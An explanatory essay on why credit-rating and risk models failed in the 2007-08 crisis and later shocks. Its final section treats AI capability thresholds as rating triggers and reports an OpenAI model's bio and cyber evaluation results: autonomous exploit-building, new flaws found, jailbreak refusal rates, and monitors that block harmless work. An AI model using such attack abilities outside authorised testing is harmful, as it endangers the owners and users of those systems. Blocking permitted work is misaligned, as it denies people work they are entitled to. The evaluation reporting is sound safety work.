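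A national fall in house prices is especially dangerous for a CDO because a large pool of loans protects investors only against individual bad luck. If one borrower falls ill and another loses his job, payments on hundreds of other loans make up for the missed payments, but a national fall in house prices affects all the loans. Mortgage pools were also less varied than their size implied, because many of the loans came from the same areas and years.

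As a pool grows, individual bad luck averages out, and a senior tranche fails almost only when the whole economy does badly. Coval and colleagues compare such tranches to catastrophe bonds, which stop paying after a disaster such as a hurricane. A company's bond with the same rating might default because of fraud while the investor's other holdings were doing well, but the tranche would fail when most of those holdings were also losing value. The rating does not distinguish between these risks, and they argue that investors therefore accepted yields on the tranches that were much too low.

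### How lenders changed

Even a model with the right data on house prices could have failed, because lenders were changing how they chose borrowers. Suppose two people with the same credit score apply for the same mortgage, and one of them is about to lose her job. A lender that plans to keep the loan has a good reason to find this out, but one that plans to sell it has much less, because a distant investor can't verify what the lender learned and will pay the same price for either loan. If lenders stop checking, more people who are about to lose their jobs get mortgages, and their credit scores don't show the added risk.

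Economists call facts such as credit scores hard information, and facts that an outsider can't verify soft information. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) used data on subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 to test whether the loss of soft information made default models unreliable. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to be pooled rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

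The researchers first checked how lenders set interest rates. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information should matter most. Lenders therefore seem to have stopped using much of what they had learned about individual borrowers.

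Rajan and colleagues then built a default model similar to one that S&P used. They fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6.1% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Proportionally, this error is almost as large as the one that lowered the CDO-squared's senior tranche from AAA to the B range.

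The errors were even larger for loans made in 2005 and 2006, but those borrowers also faced falling house prices. The researchers therefore made the test easier for the model. They refitted it each year using all earlier loans, and then also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known.

| Version of the model | Underestimate, 2005 loans | Underestimate, 2006 loans |
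|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted, with actual house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

Giving the model perfect information about house prices removed about half of the remaining error, but it made little difference for loans made between 2001 and 2004.

Two further tests suggest that lost soft information was at least partly responsible. When the researchers used earlier loans with little paperwork to predict defaults in 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero, as expected if lenders had not yet changed. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork than for fully documented ones. The two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same neighbourhoods, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the difference.

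An important weakness of the study is that Rajan and colleagues did not know how many loans each lender sold, so they could only compare earlier years with later ones. Anything else that made borrowers riskier over the same period, without affecting the reported data, could have caused similar errors. They considered whether cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but that should have made interest rates at a given credit score vary more, and they varied less. They also found no sign that borrowers with low scores had been the most likely to inflate their scores.

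These figures come from a draft of the study. The version Rajan and colleagues published in 2015 puts more emphasis on lenders' incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when other facts suggest the borrower is a bad risk. This is close to Goodhart's law. Credit scores had predicted defaults well partly because lenders were also checking other things, and the scores became less reliable when investors' trust in them made those checks unprofitable.

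### Value-at-risk

Banks have a similar problem when they estimate how much they could lose by trading. Value-at-risk is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely, usually on one day in 100. If a $100 million portfolio has a value-at-risk of $2.3 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. International rules have tied banks' capital to this measure since 1996.

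The six common methods that Danielsson and colleagues compared disagreed sharply in the crashes of 1987 and 2008. They differ partly in how they use past data. Suppose one bank gives equal weight to the last 1,000 days, and another gives most of the weight to recent ones. While a typical daily price movement is 1%, both estimate a value-at-risk of about $2.3 million. Then a crisis begins, and for 20 days the typical movement is 4%. The first bank's estimate rises only to about $2.7 million, because the 20 days are a small part of its data. The second bank's rises to about $7.9 million. The choice of method, which made no difference before the crisis, now changes the estimate by a factor of three.

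The disagreement could be even greater for individual companies than for the market as a whole. In the recession that began in December 2007, the highest estimate for shares in AIG, a large insurer, was at one point nearly 14 times the lowest. Danielsson and colleagues also recorded the largest such ratio for each of the 439 financial companies in their sample, and the median was 7.6.

They argue that no single method caused the disagreement, since leaving out any one of the six barely changed the long-run average for the S&P 500. But leaving out one method, which allows for more frequent extreme price movements, lowered the peak ratio for the recession from 6.7 to 4.4, though the other five still disagreed widely.

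*Marginals Versus Copulas* (2021) found the same pattern among models that had all passed a backtest. Between 2004 and 2018, their value-at-risk estimates differed by an average of 0.165% of the portfolio's value, or $165,000 on $100 million. In 2008 and 2009 the average was 0.286%, and nearly all the largest disagreements came in the last three months of 2008.

Reforms that regulators proposed in 2013, after the financial crisis, might have made this worse. They would have replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, and calculated it from overlapping ten-day periods. For the S&P 500, Danielsson and colleagues found that the average ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest would rise from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, because one terrible day then appears in ten observations, and some methods react to this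 more than others.

### Whether the inputs were to blame

A defender of the rating models could say that their mathematics was sound and that people put in the wrong numbers. The two-loan formula and the calculation for 100 independent loans are both correct. With the right default rates and correlations, the agencies would have given much lower grades. Some errors also came from outside the models, including the adjustments by analysts that Griffin and Tang found.

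This defence is partly right. In the tests by Rajan and colleagues, data on house prices removed 9 of the 15.1 points of error for the 2006 loans. A bad forecast of house prices doesn't explain the other 6.1 points, though some of them may reflect local price falls that a state average missed. If the rest came from changes in lending, a credit score of 600 no longer implied the same risk, and entering the scores more accurately would not have helped.

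The models also had faults. Moody's admitted in May 2008 that a bug in one of its models had led it to wrongly give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of debt. An analyst at one agency complained in an April 2007 email, later published by the SEC, that her firm's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. Waldmann criticizes a more basic assumption in the standard models, that borrowers' hidden variables followed a joint normal distribution (a bell curve for many variables at once). He says there was no justification for it. The assumption lets an analyst predict how often borrowers will collapse together from how their fortunes move together in ordinary times. That relationship may not hold in a panic, when forced sales push down the prices of everything at once.

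Even with a perfect formula, entering a single number for something so uncertain would have been a mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks the default rate in the 100-loan example is equally likely to be 5% or 6%. If she enters the midpoint, 5.5%, the second CDO's tranche appears to have a 2.4% chance of failing. If she instead calculates the risk at each rate and averages the results, she gets about 12%, which is five times as high and is the correct figure given what she knows. Using the midpoint is a modelling error, because her inputs were as good as anyone could expect.

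Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the models*, considers statistical risk models useful for the frequent, small losses a bank manages from day to day, but not for events that threaten the whole financial system. A bank can check its forecasts of small losses against hundreds of ordinary days. An agency grading a CDO tranche AAA had to forecast system-wide events, since the tranche was likely to fail only in a severe downturn.

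Coval and colleagues think the agencies could have largely fixed the problem by averaging over the possible default rates and correlations, as the analyst did in the last example. They acknowledge that this would have produced far fewer AAA grades. An agency that adopted the method on its own would therefore have risked losing the banks' business to a competitor that still entered a single number.

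## How confidence in ratings breaks down in a market shock

A bond rating that is too high does little harm at first. The bond pays interest on time, and an owner who never has to sell may not notice the mistake for years. But in 2007, the market for highly rated mortgage securities collapsed within months, before most of the losses on the underlying loans had occurred.

### From late mortgage payments to mass downgrades

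Mortgage defaults began to rise in late 2006. Lenders that made short-term loans to mortgage companies such as New Century were among the first to react. Many of these loans were repos, in which the borrower sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back soon afterwards. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, repo lenders became less willing to accept subprime mortgages as collateral. They also shortened their loans, eventually to a single day, so that they could refuse to renew them as soon as they had doubts. New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

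Many investors could not tell which securities were sound. Mayer (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, quotes James Cayne, the former head of Bear Stearns, as saying that his firm relied on the rating and that "none of us was equipped" to compare one bank's AA securities with another's. Regulators had made a similar mistake. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that many of them had assumed AAA securities would always be easy to sell. Without their own analysis, investors could not keep the good securities and sell the bad ones, so they had to trust all of them or none.

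The agencies were slow to downgrade. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) reports that investigators later found senior managers knew by early 2007 that they needed to downgrade mortgage securities and CDOs, but the mass downgrades began only in July. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the staff of a Senate subcommittee, describes another wave in October. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

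Moody's made 986 downgrades of securities backed by pooled loans in 2006, 8,109 in 2007, and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. The average downgrade also grew, from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.8 in 2008. A six-notch downgrade takes a security from A- to BB-, well below investment grade.

Downgrades came in bulk partly because an agency used the same model for thousands of securities. When it corrected an assumption about mortgages, the correction applied to all of those securities. A CDO's rating also depended on the ratings of the tranches in its pool, so each round of mortgage downgrades led to a round of CDO downgrades.

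Rating agencies later downgraded most of the top ratings they gave in the last years of the boom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. deHaan cites Senate figures showing that, of the CDOs issued with AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, 90% had been downgraded within two years and 80% had fallen to speculative grade. Historically, far fewer than 1% of AAA ratings had fallen that far.

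These percentages exaggerate how much investors in AAA mortgage securities lost in the end. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that losses on such securities averaged about 2.3% by 2013, although many had traded at prices that implied much larger losses. The ratings still failed seriously, since the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee puts the historical expected loss on AAA investments at less than 0.05%. CDOs made from the middle tranches of mortgage securities did far worse.

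The Senate staff concluded that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis", as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. This probably overstates their role, because two Bear Stearns hedge funds were already collapsing in June 2007, and prices of the riskier mortgage tranches had fallen sharply in February. The downgrades confirmed what some traders already believed, but they also spread that view to everyone else and had legal and contractual consequences that a trader's opinion did not.

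### Rating triggers

A rating trigger is a contract term or rule that forces an action when a rating falls below a set grade. A loan contract might let the bank demand immediate repayment if the borrower's rating drops below BBB-. Mayer describes insurance rules that required insurers to sell any bond that fell below BBB, and many pension funds had similar limits.

Each trigger makes sense for the person it protects. A lender wants its money back before a weak borrower runs out of cash, and a pensioner doesn't want her fund to own junk bonds. But triggers cause trouble when many contracts use the same threshold. If a fall from BBB- to BB+ forces 50 funds to sell a bond, 50 of its most likely buyers will instead be trying to sell it in the same week.

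Triggers can also cause the default that a downgrade warns of. Suppose a company has $300 million in cash and owes $1 billion, which it can comfortably repay over ten years. If a one-notch downgrade lets its lenders demand $500 million at once, the company may go bankrupt. An agency that knows about the trigger must either keep a rating it no longer believes or lower it and help cause the default.

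The effect of a downgrade is usually hard to separate from the effect of the bad news behind it. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research by Heitor Almeida and colleagues that used government downgrades to separate the two. Agencies rarely rate a company higher than its own government, so when they downgrade a government, they tend to downgrade companies with the same rating too, while lower-rated companies are less affected. The companies with the same rating as their government were downgraded by 0.7 notches more than the others, and they cut their investment more and paid more to borrow. So a downgrade seems to do some harm of its own, even when the company's business has not deteriorated more than other companies'.

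### How a forced sale spreads

Rating triggers do the most damage when investors have bought bonds with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of AAA bonds. Its lender requires the fund's own capital to be at least 10% of the bonds' value.

The bonds' price then falls by 2%. The fund's capital drops from $10 million to $8 million, which can support only $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million of them to repay part of its loan. Other funds are in the same position, and their sales push the price down by another 3%. An agency now downgrades the bonds, and the lender raises its requirement from 10% to 20%.

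| | Bonds | Loan | Fund's own capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | $90m | $10m |
| Price falls by 2% | $98m | $90m | $8m |
| Fund sells $18m of bonds | $80m | $72m | $8m |
| Price falls by another 3% | $77.6m | $72m | $5.6m |
| Lender requires 20%, and fund sells $49.6m of bonds | $28m | $22.4m | $5.6m |

The price has fallen by about 5% and no issuer has missed a payment, but the fund has sold about 70% of its bonds. If the lender had kept its requirement at 10%, the fund would have needed to sell only about 40%. An investor who had bought the same bonds without borrowing would have lost $5 million on paper but could have kept them.

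In the table, the fund sells at the current price. In a panic it would probably get less, and then have to sell even more. Its sales also lower the price that other owners must use to value the same bonds. Some of those owners will reach their own lenders' limits, even though they never dealt with the fund.

Lower prices can also lead to further downgrades. An agency may downgrade a bank or insurer that has lost capital on its holdings or can no longer borrow, though it does not downgrade a sound bond just because its price has fallen. In 2007 the losses also closed the market for new mortgage securities. Homeowners who had planned to refinance no longer could, and more of them defaulted, which made the original bad news worse.

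### Debt that nobody investigates

Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström explain why a fall as small as 5% can stop people from trading. They argue that debt is easy to trade in normal times because nobody has a reason to investigate it.

Suppose a bond will repay $100 if the loans behind it are sound and $60 if they are not, and a proper study of the loans costs $1 per bond. If only one bond in 1,000 is unsound, a bond is worth $99.96 on average, and a buyer who did the study would save about four cents. So nobody does the study, and everyone can trade without worrying that the other side knows more.

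Now suppose bad news raises the share of unsound bonds to one in ten. The average value falls only to $96, but the study would now save a buyer $3.60. Some owners also pay for the study, then keep their sound bonds and sell the unsound ones. If half the owners do this while the rest offer their bonds for sale as before, the share of unsound bonds on the market rises from 10% to about 18%. A buyer who has not done the study should now pay no more than about $92.70. If more owners investigate, the bonds for sale get even worse, and a buyer who can't judge them may leave the market.

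On this account, buyers had good reason to rely on the grade, because studying a bond that is almost certainly safe wastes money, and trading works better when neither side has studied it. But when a study suddenly becomes worthwhile, nobody has built the skill or collected the data to do it. The theory also complicates reform, because publishing more details about each security may give experts an advantage over everyone else and make the market less liquid.

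### Risks left out of mind

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny think investors made a mistake. In their model, people consider the outcomes that come readily to mind and neglect unlikely ones. If investors never think about a national fall in house prices, they see a AAA mortgage tranche as a perfect substitute for a government bond. Banks can then create and sell far more of these tranches than they could if buyers understood the risk.

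When bad news brings the neglected outcome to mind, investors all realize at once that they own securities they never wanted, and they try to exchange them for government bonds. Too few people have both the spare cash and the willingness to bear the risk to buy the amount that the banks have sold. Prices can therefore fall below what even a well-informed investor would consider fair. In the model, this can happen even if nobody has borrowed money, although borrowing makes the fall worse.

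Fitch's staff reportedly assumed on the conference call that house prices would keep rising, which fits this account well. Wang and Weitzner (2024), in *The Impact of Beliefs on Credit Markets*, provide more systematic evidence that mistaken beliefs affect ratings. They compared forecasts by Moody's and S&P with those of other financial institutions from 2002 to 2018. When the two agencies were more optimistic than the others about the credit market, they gave higher ratings, but their extra optimism did not help predict what happened. The agencies' economists were also more optimistic when the value of their own homes had risen. These findings suggest that an agency can inflate ratings without intending to please an issuer, though they don't show that anyone neglected a rare disaster.

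The two accounts differ over whether investors were paid enough for the risk before the crisis. Dang and his colleagues can explain a panic even if investors were paid enough. Gennaioli and his colleagues predict that yields were too low, as Coval and colleagues found for senior CDO tranches. The small final losses on many AAA mortgage securities fit either account, since both allow for prices that fall too far. Each account may be right about a different group of buyers.

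### Everyone acting on the same model

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin focus more on what investors do once they become nervous. They compare a market crisis to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in June 2000, when the footbridge began to sway. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance. Because they were all responding to the same movement, they began to step in time, which made the bridge sway more. An engineer who assumed that a thousand people would walk independently would have thought this almost impossible.

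Banks that use the same risk model can also end up acting at the same time. Suppose ten banks each own $1 billion of shares, and each has a rule that its value-at-risk must not exceed $23 million. In calm conditions their models estimate value-at-risk at 2.3% of the holding, so all ten are at the limit. If daily price movements double, value-at-risk doubles too, and each bank must sell $500 million of shares, for a total of $5 billion across the ten. These sales cause larger price movements, which raise the models' risk estimates, and the banks have to sell again.

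A single bank that followed this rule would be acting prudently, but the other nine doing the same creates a danger that Danielsson and Shin call endogenous risk. Better ratings could not remove this risk, because it would exist even if every grade were accurate and every investor understood the bonds. Banks with different models or longer time horizons could help, because some of them might buy while others sold.

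### AIG's collateral calls

The collapse of American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion of assets, involved nearly every part of this process. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG received a regular fee and promised to compensate the buyer if a CDO defaulted. AIG had a very high credit rating when it sold them, so buyers demanded little collateral at first. But AIG had to hand over collateral, usually cash, if the CDO lost value or AIG's rating fell.

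AIG therefore needed cash long before most of the CDOs were due to repay anything. By August 2008 it had posted $16.5 billion of collateral, according to a ProPublica timeline. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reports that AIG warned that month that further downgrades could bring demands for more than $14 billion.

On September 15, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P cut AIG by three notches, from AA- to A-, and Moody's cut it by two, from Aa3 to A2. AIG was still comfortably investment grade. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in its *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) that the downgrades left the company needing another $20 billion for collateral and payments to end contracts. Other firms increasingly refused to deal with it, and insurance regulators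 stopped its subsidiaries from lending to the parent company. On September 16, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

By November, AIG had borrowed so much from the government that officials feared another downgrade, which would have brought more demands for cash. The Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG shares, and the company used the money to repay part of its loan. GAO says this restructuring was critical to keeping AIG's ratings. The rating agencies told GAO that they took no part in the decisions, but officials had to consider how the agencies would react.

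Credit default swaps caused only part of AIG's trouble. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) point to the company's securities lending, in which its life insurers lent out bonds in return for cash. The borrowers could usually return a bond and ask for their cash back within a month. Lenders normally keep this cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG had put 65% of it into assets that depended on house prices and the repayment of household and commercial debts. Borrowers demanded $24 billion between September 12 and 30, and AIG had to pay back $5.2 billion on September 15 alone.

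The borrowers behaved like bank depositors who suspect that only the first to withdraw will get all their money back, so this run could start without rating triggers. AIG's earlier downgrades in May and June had probably made them more nervous, but so had its large losses.

AIG's executives had insisted that the mortgage assets were "money good", meaning that every payment would arrive even if prices fell for a while. McDonald and Paulson followed the assets until October 2014 and found that a number of them had suffered permanent write-downs, so the executives were wrong. AIG was short of cash, but it had also lost at least $21 billion on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps. Still, panic had pushed some of the prices below what the assets would eventually return. The Federal Reserve, which could wait, eventually made a profit on the mortgage assets it took over, including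 those it had bought from the securities lending business for $20.5 billion, against a face value of $39.3 billion.

### Whether ratings failed or only worked slowly

The agencies can fairly say that they keep ratings stable on purpose, so nobody should expect ratings to move as fast as prices. Faster rating changes might even make a panic worse, because they would set off triggers whenever investors became alarmed.

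This is a good defence of an agency that lowers a company's grade by one notch six months late, but it does not explain why 80% of a group of AAA-rated CDOs fell to speculative grade. Those grades were wrong when the agencies assigned them, and waiting for the business cycle to turn would not have made them right. The delay also hurt owners, because gradual downgrades from 2006 would have given them some time to sell or raise capital. Instead, the agencies waited until the evidence was overwhelming and then issued several years' worth of downgrades at once.

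A stronger defence is that the failure was limited to certain products. deHaan studied ratings of American companies outside the financial sector from 2004 to 2013. In his sample, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted before the crisis still had an investment-grade rating a year before default. None of those that defaulted from July 2007 onwards did. The ratings also became better at ranking companies by risk and showed no general loss of stability.

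The result is only partly reassuring because deHaan excluded financial companies, including AIG and Lehman Brothers. All three large agencies still rated Lehman in the A range when it went bankrupt. He also counted every bond separately for each agency that rated it, so one large company with many bonds could have accounted for much of the 27.1%. Still, he used many tests and found almost no evidence that corporate ratings got worse. Agencies had been rating companies for a century, but had rated mortgage securities and CDOs for only about ten years.

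Lenders relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, even though those ratings had continued to perform well. DeHaan compared loans made before the crisis with loans made from July 2009 onward. In the later loans, interest rates were less closely related to borrowers' ratings, and fewer contracts included a clause that automatically adjusted the rate when the rating changed.

DeHaan attributes the decline in reliance on ratings to the damage the mortgage failures had done to the agencies' overall reputation. Two details support this explanation. Reliance on Fitch, which had been criticized less, fell less than reliance on Moody's and S&P, and lenders began to use ratings more again in the later years of the study. He acknowledges that lenders may instead have changed their attitude to risk. But if he is right, investors who can't check a grade also can't easily tell which grades to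 stop trusting, because good and bad ratings carry the same letters and the same brand.

### March 2020

When Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the extra yield on American investment-grade corporate bonds rose from about one percentage point to four within a few weeks. Investors withdrew record sums from bond funds, which had to sell whatever they could. Even US government bonds became hard to trade, which can be explained by forced sales, as funds, dealers and companies all needed cash at the same time. A loss of faith in ratings cannot explain the selling, because nobody seriously doubted that the American government would pay.

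Ratings still mattered at the boundary between investment and speculative grade, because investors feared that mass downgrades would force funds to sell. More than half of the investment-grade corporate market by value was rated in the BBB range, just above that boundary. S&P cut Ford to speculative grade on March 25, and about $36 billion of the company's debt lost investment-grade status.

The Federal Reserve announced on March 23 that it would buy corporate bonds, and later included companies that had just lost their investment-grade ratings. Prices began to recover weeks before it bought anything, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. The promise to buy apparently caused most of the recovery, which suggests that doubt about repayment was not the main problem. It is harder to know how the ratings would have performed without this help, because cheap credit kept many weak companies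 in business.

Tranches backed by company loans held up much better in the 2020 shock than mortgage CDOs had in 2008. However, the finance researchers John Griffin and Jordan Nickerson found that between March and August 2020, Moody's and S&P downgraded about a quarter of the loans in these pools but only about 2% of the tranches by value. Either the tranches had ample protection or the agencies were slow to recognize the damage, and the quick recovery left it unclear which.

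### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank owned large amounts of US government bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. These had almost no risk of default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank's unrealized loss on the bonds it planned to keep was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. Like the insurer that had to sell an AAA bond for 85 cents, the bank was in trouble even though the borrowers were sound.

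Ratings influenced when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Moody's had told the bank it was considering a downgrade, and the bank tried to prevent a severe one by selling $21 billion of bonds and seeking new capital. On March 8, 2023, it announced the plan and a $1.8 billion loss on the sale. Moody's cut its rating by one notch that evening, from A3 to Baa1, which was still investment grade. The next day, depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

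The announcement probably frightened depositors more than the downgrade did. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology companies whose founders and investors talked to each other constantly. The depositors behaved much as Dang and his colleagues would predict. A business with $5 million in the bank had never had a reason to study the bank's bond holdings, and once it had one, withdrawing the money was easier than studying them.

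First Republic, which also relied on large deposits, then began to lose customers. S&P cut the bank's rating by four notches to BB+ on March 15 and by another three on March 19. The bank failed on May 1. The downgrades came after the run had started, but they probably made it harder for the bank to recover.

### Tricolor and First Brands

Two bankruptcies in September 2025 tested whether doubt about a few borrowers would spread to a whole market. Tricolor was a Texas company that sold used cars and lent money to buyers with poor credit. Only months before it collapsed, it sold securities backed by these loans, with the top tranches rated AAA. Federal prosecutors later alleged that Tricolor had pledged the same loans to more than one lender, and that it claimed about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only about $1.4 billion.

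First Brands, which made car parts, owed more than $10 billion. It had raised some of this by selling its customers' unpaid invoices, and creditors suspected it of selling some of them more than once. Moody's and S&P had rated the company well below investment grade, so its lenders knew it was risky. Even so, its main loans fell from close to full value to less than 40 cents on the dollar in a few weeks. Prosecutors have charged executives of the company with fraud.

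Bank shares fell sharply in October, when two regional banks disclosed problems with other loans. Investors also scrutinized private lending more closely, where private letter ratings are common. But there was no widespread selling of AAA securities. JPMorgan Chase lost about $170 million on Tricolor, a trivial amount for a bank of its size, and few owners of similar securities had to sell.

A diversified investor can absorb the loss from a fraud at one lender, and the Tricolor case gave investors no strong reason to think most other borrowers were lying too. In 2007, by contrast, the mistake about house prices affected every mortgage pool. The calm after Tricolor is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if investors discovered a mistake common to thousands of private loans.

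### Stress tests and softer triggers

Since the crisis, regulators have relied heavily on stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The American test of 2009 helped end the panic. The Federal Reserve examined the 19 largest banks, published the results for each, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that could not find it elsewhere. Investors got information they could not have collected themselves and good reason to believe that even the weak banks would survive.

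A stress test without that promise can do much less. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Investors then came to doubt passes as well as high ratings.

Stress tests can also miss risks outside the limited set of conditions they cover. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that it was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. It might well have passed, because the main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed a recession in which interest rates fell, while the danger to the bank came from rising rates. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish more about its models and invite comments on its scenarios in advance. This would help outsiders find mistakes, but it would also help banks choose assets that do well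 in the test.

Most tests examine each bank separately, so they can miss the kind of feedback that Danielsson and Shin describe. The Bank of England tried to include this feedback in an exercise completed in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors how they would respond to the same shock, then examined how their responses would affect each other. Some participants were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. An exercise like this depends on participants' predictions of their own behaviour, but it can reveal inconsistent plans before a crisis.

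Regulators have also made some triggers less abrupt. International rules now require large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover the payments due if their own rating fell by three notches, the size of S&P's cut to AIG. Other rules require most large users of swaps to exchange collateral daily as prices change. Under these rules, a firm in AIG's position would have had to find the cash gradually, and would probably have sold far fewer swaps.

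Daily collateral can cause its own problems because everyone has to find more cash whenever prices move sharply. In March 2020, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers raised the standard deposits they require by roughly $300 billion. This protected them against defaults but added to the rush for cash.

Another approach is to suspend a trigger during a crisis. In April 2020, the European Central Bank agreed to keep accepting as collateral most bonds that had recently been investment grade, as long as their ratings stayed at BB or above. This removed one reason for banks to sell them after a downgrade. But if a central bank suspends its rules whenever enforcing them would do damage, investors may hold more of the bonds most likely to need the exception.

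Private contracts can avoid the problem more simply by raising the interest rate a little with each notch of a downgrade, instead of demanding full repayment when the rating falls below a set level. If the company with $300 million in cash had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on its $1 billion of debt after a downgrade, it would pay $2.5 million more a year. Its lenders would get some compensation for the added risk, and the downgrade would not bankrupt it.

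## What AI evaluation scores are used to justify, and what they measure

AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are much like rating triggers. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A lender and a borrower agree on a rating trigger, and an outside agency supplies the rating, whereas an AI developer writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests, and decides whether its model has reached the threshold.

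### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's set of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its danger levels include High and Critical. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

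Nobody can safely test this by asking novices to build a weapon, so OpenAI mostly uses substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, often the score of a strong human expert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for the model it released in September:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
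|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company treated it as High. Astra stayed below all four indicative thresholds for Critical, but these are less well supported. OpenAI admits that three of them were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, but a survey of different experts might have led OpenAI to set the threshold at 0.40.

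OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold if the company's leaders decide the safeguards are good enough. Before they decide, staff write a report on the safeguards and an internal advisory group makes a recommendation. A release therefore depends on two sets of scores. Tests of the model's abilities determine how strong the safeguards must be, and tests of its behaviour and of the safeguards help to justify the claim that the safeguards are strong enough.

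### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

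OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company used. On ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. But these flaws were already public, so Astra might have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

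OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The outside security firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two, both achieved by its own experts against products it didn't name. A stricter reader could have argued that Astra fell short, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.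 The label may also have advertised the model to security companies.

Because of the decision, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1 and began to release it two days later.

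Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model first to a small set of organizations and a few days later to paying ChatGPT customers, but would limit its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors are supposed to catch what the model fails to refuse. They can also block harmless work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains.

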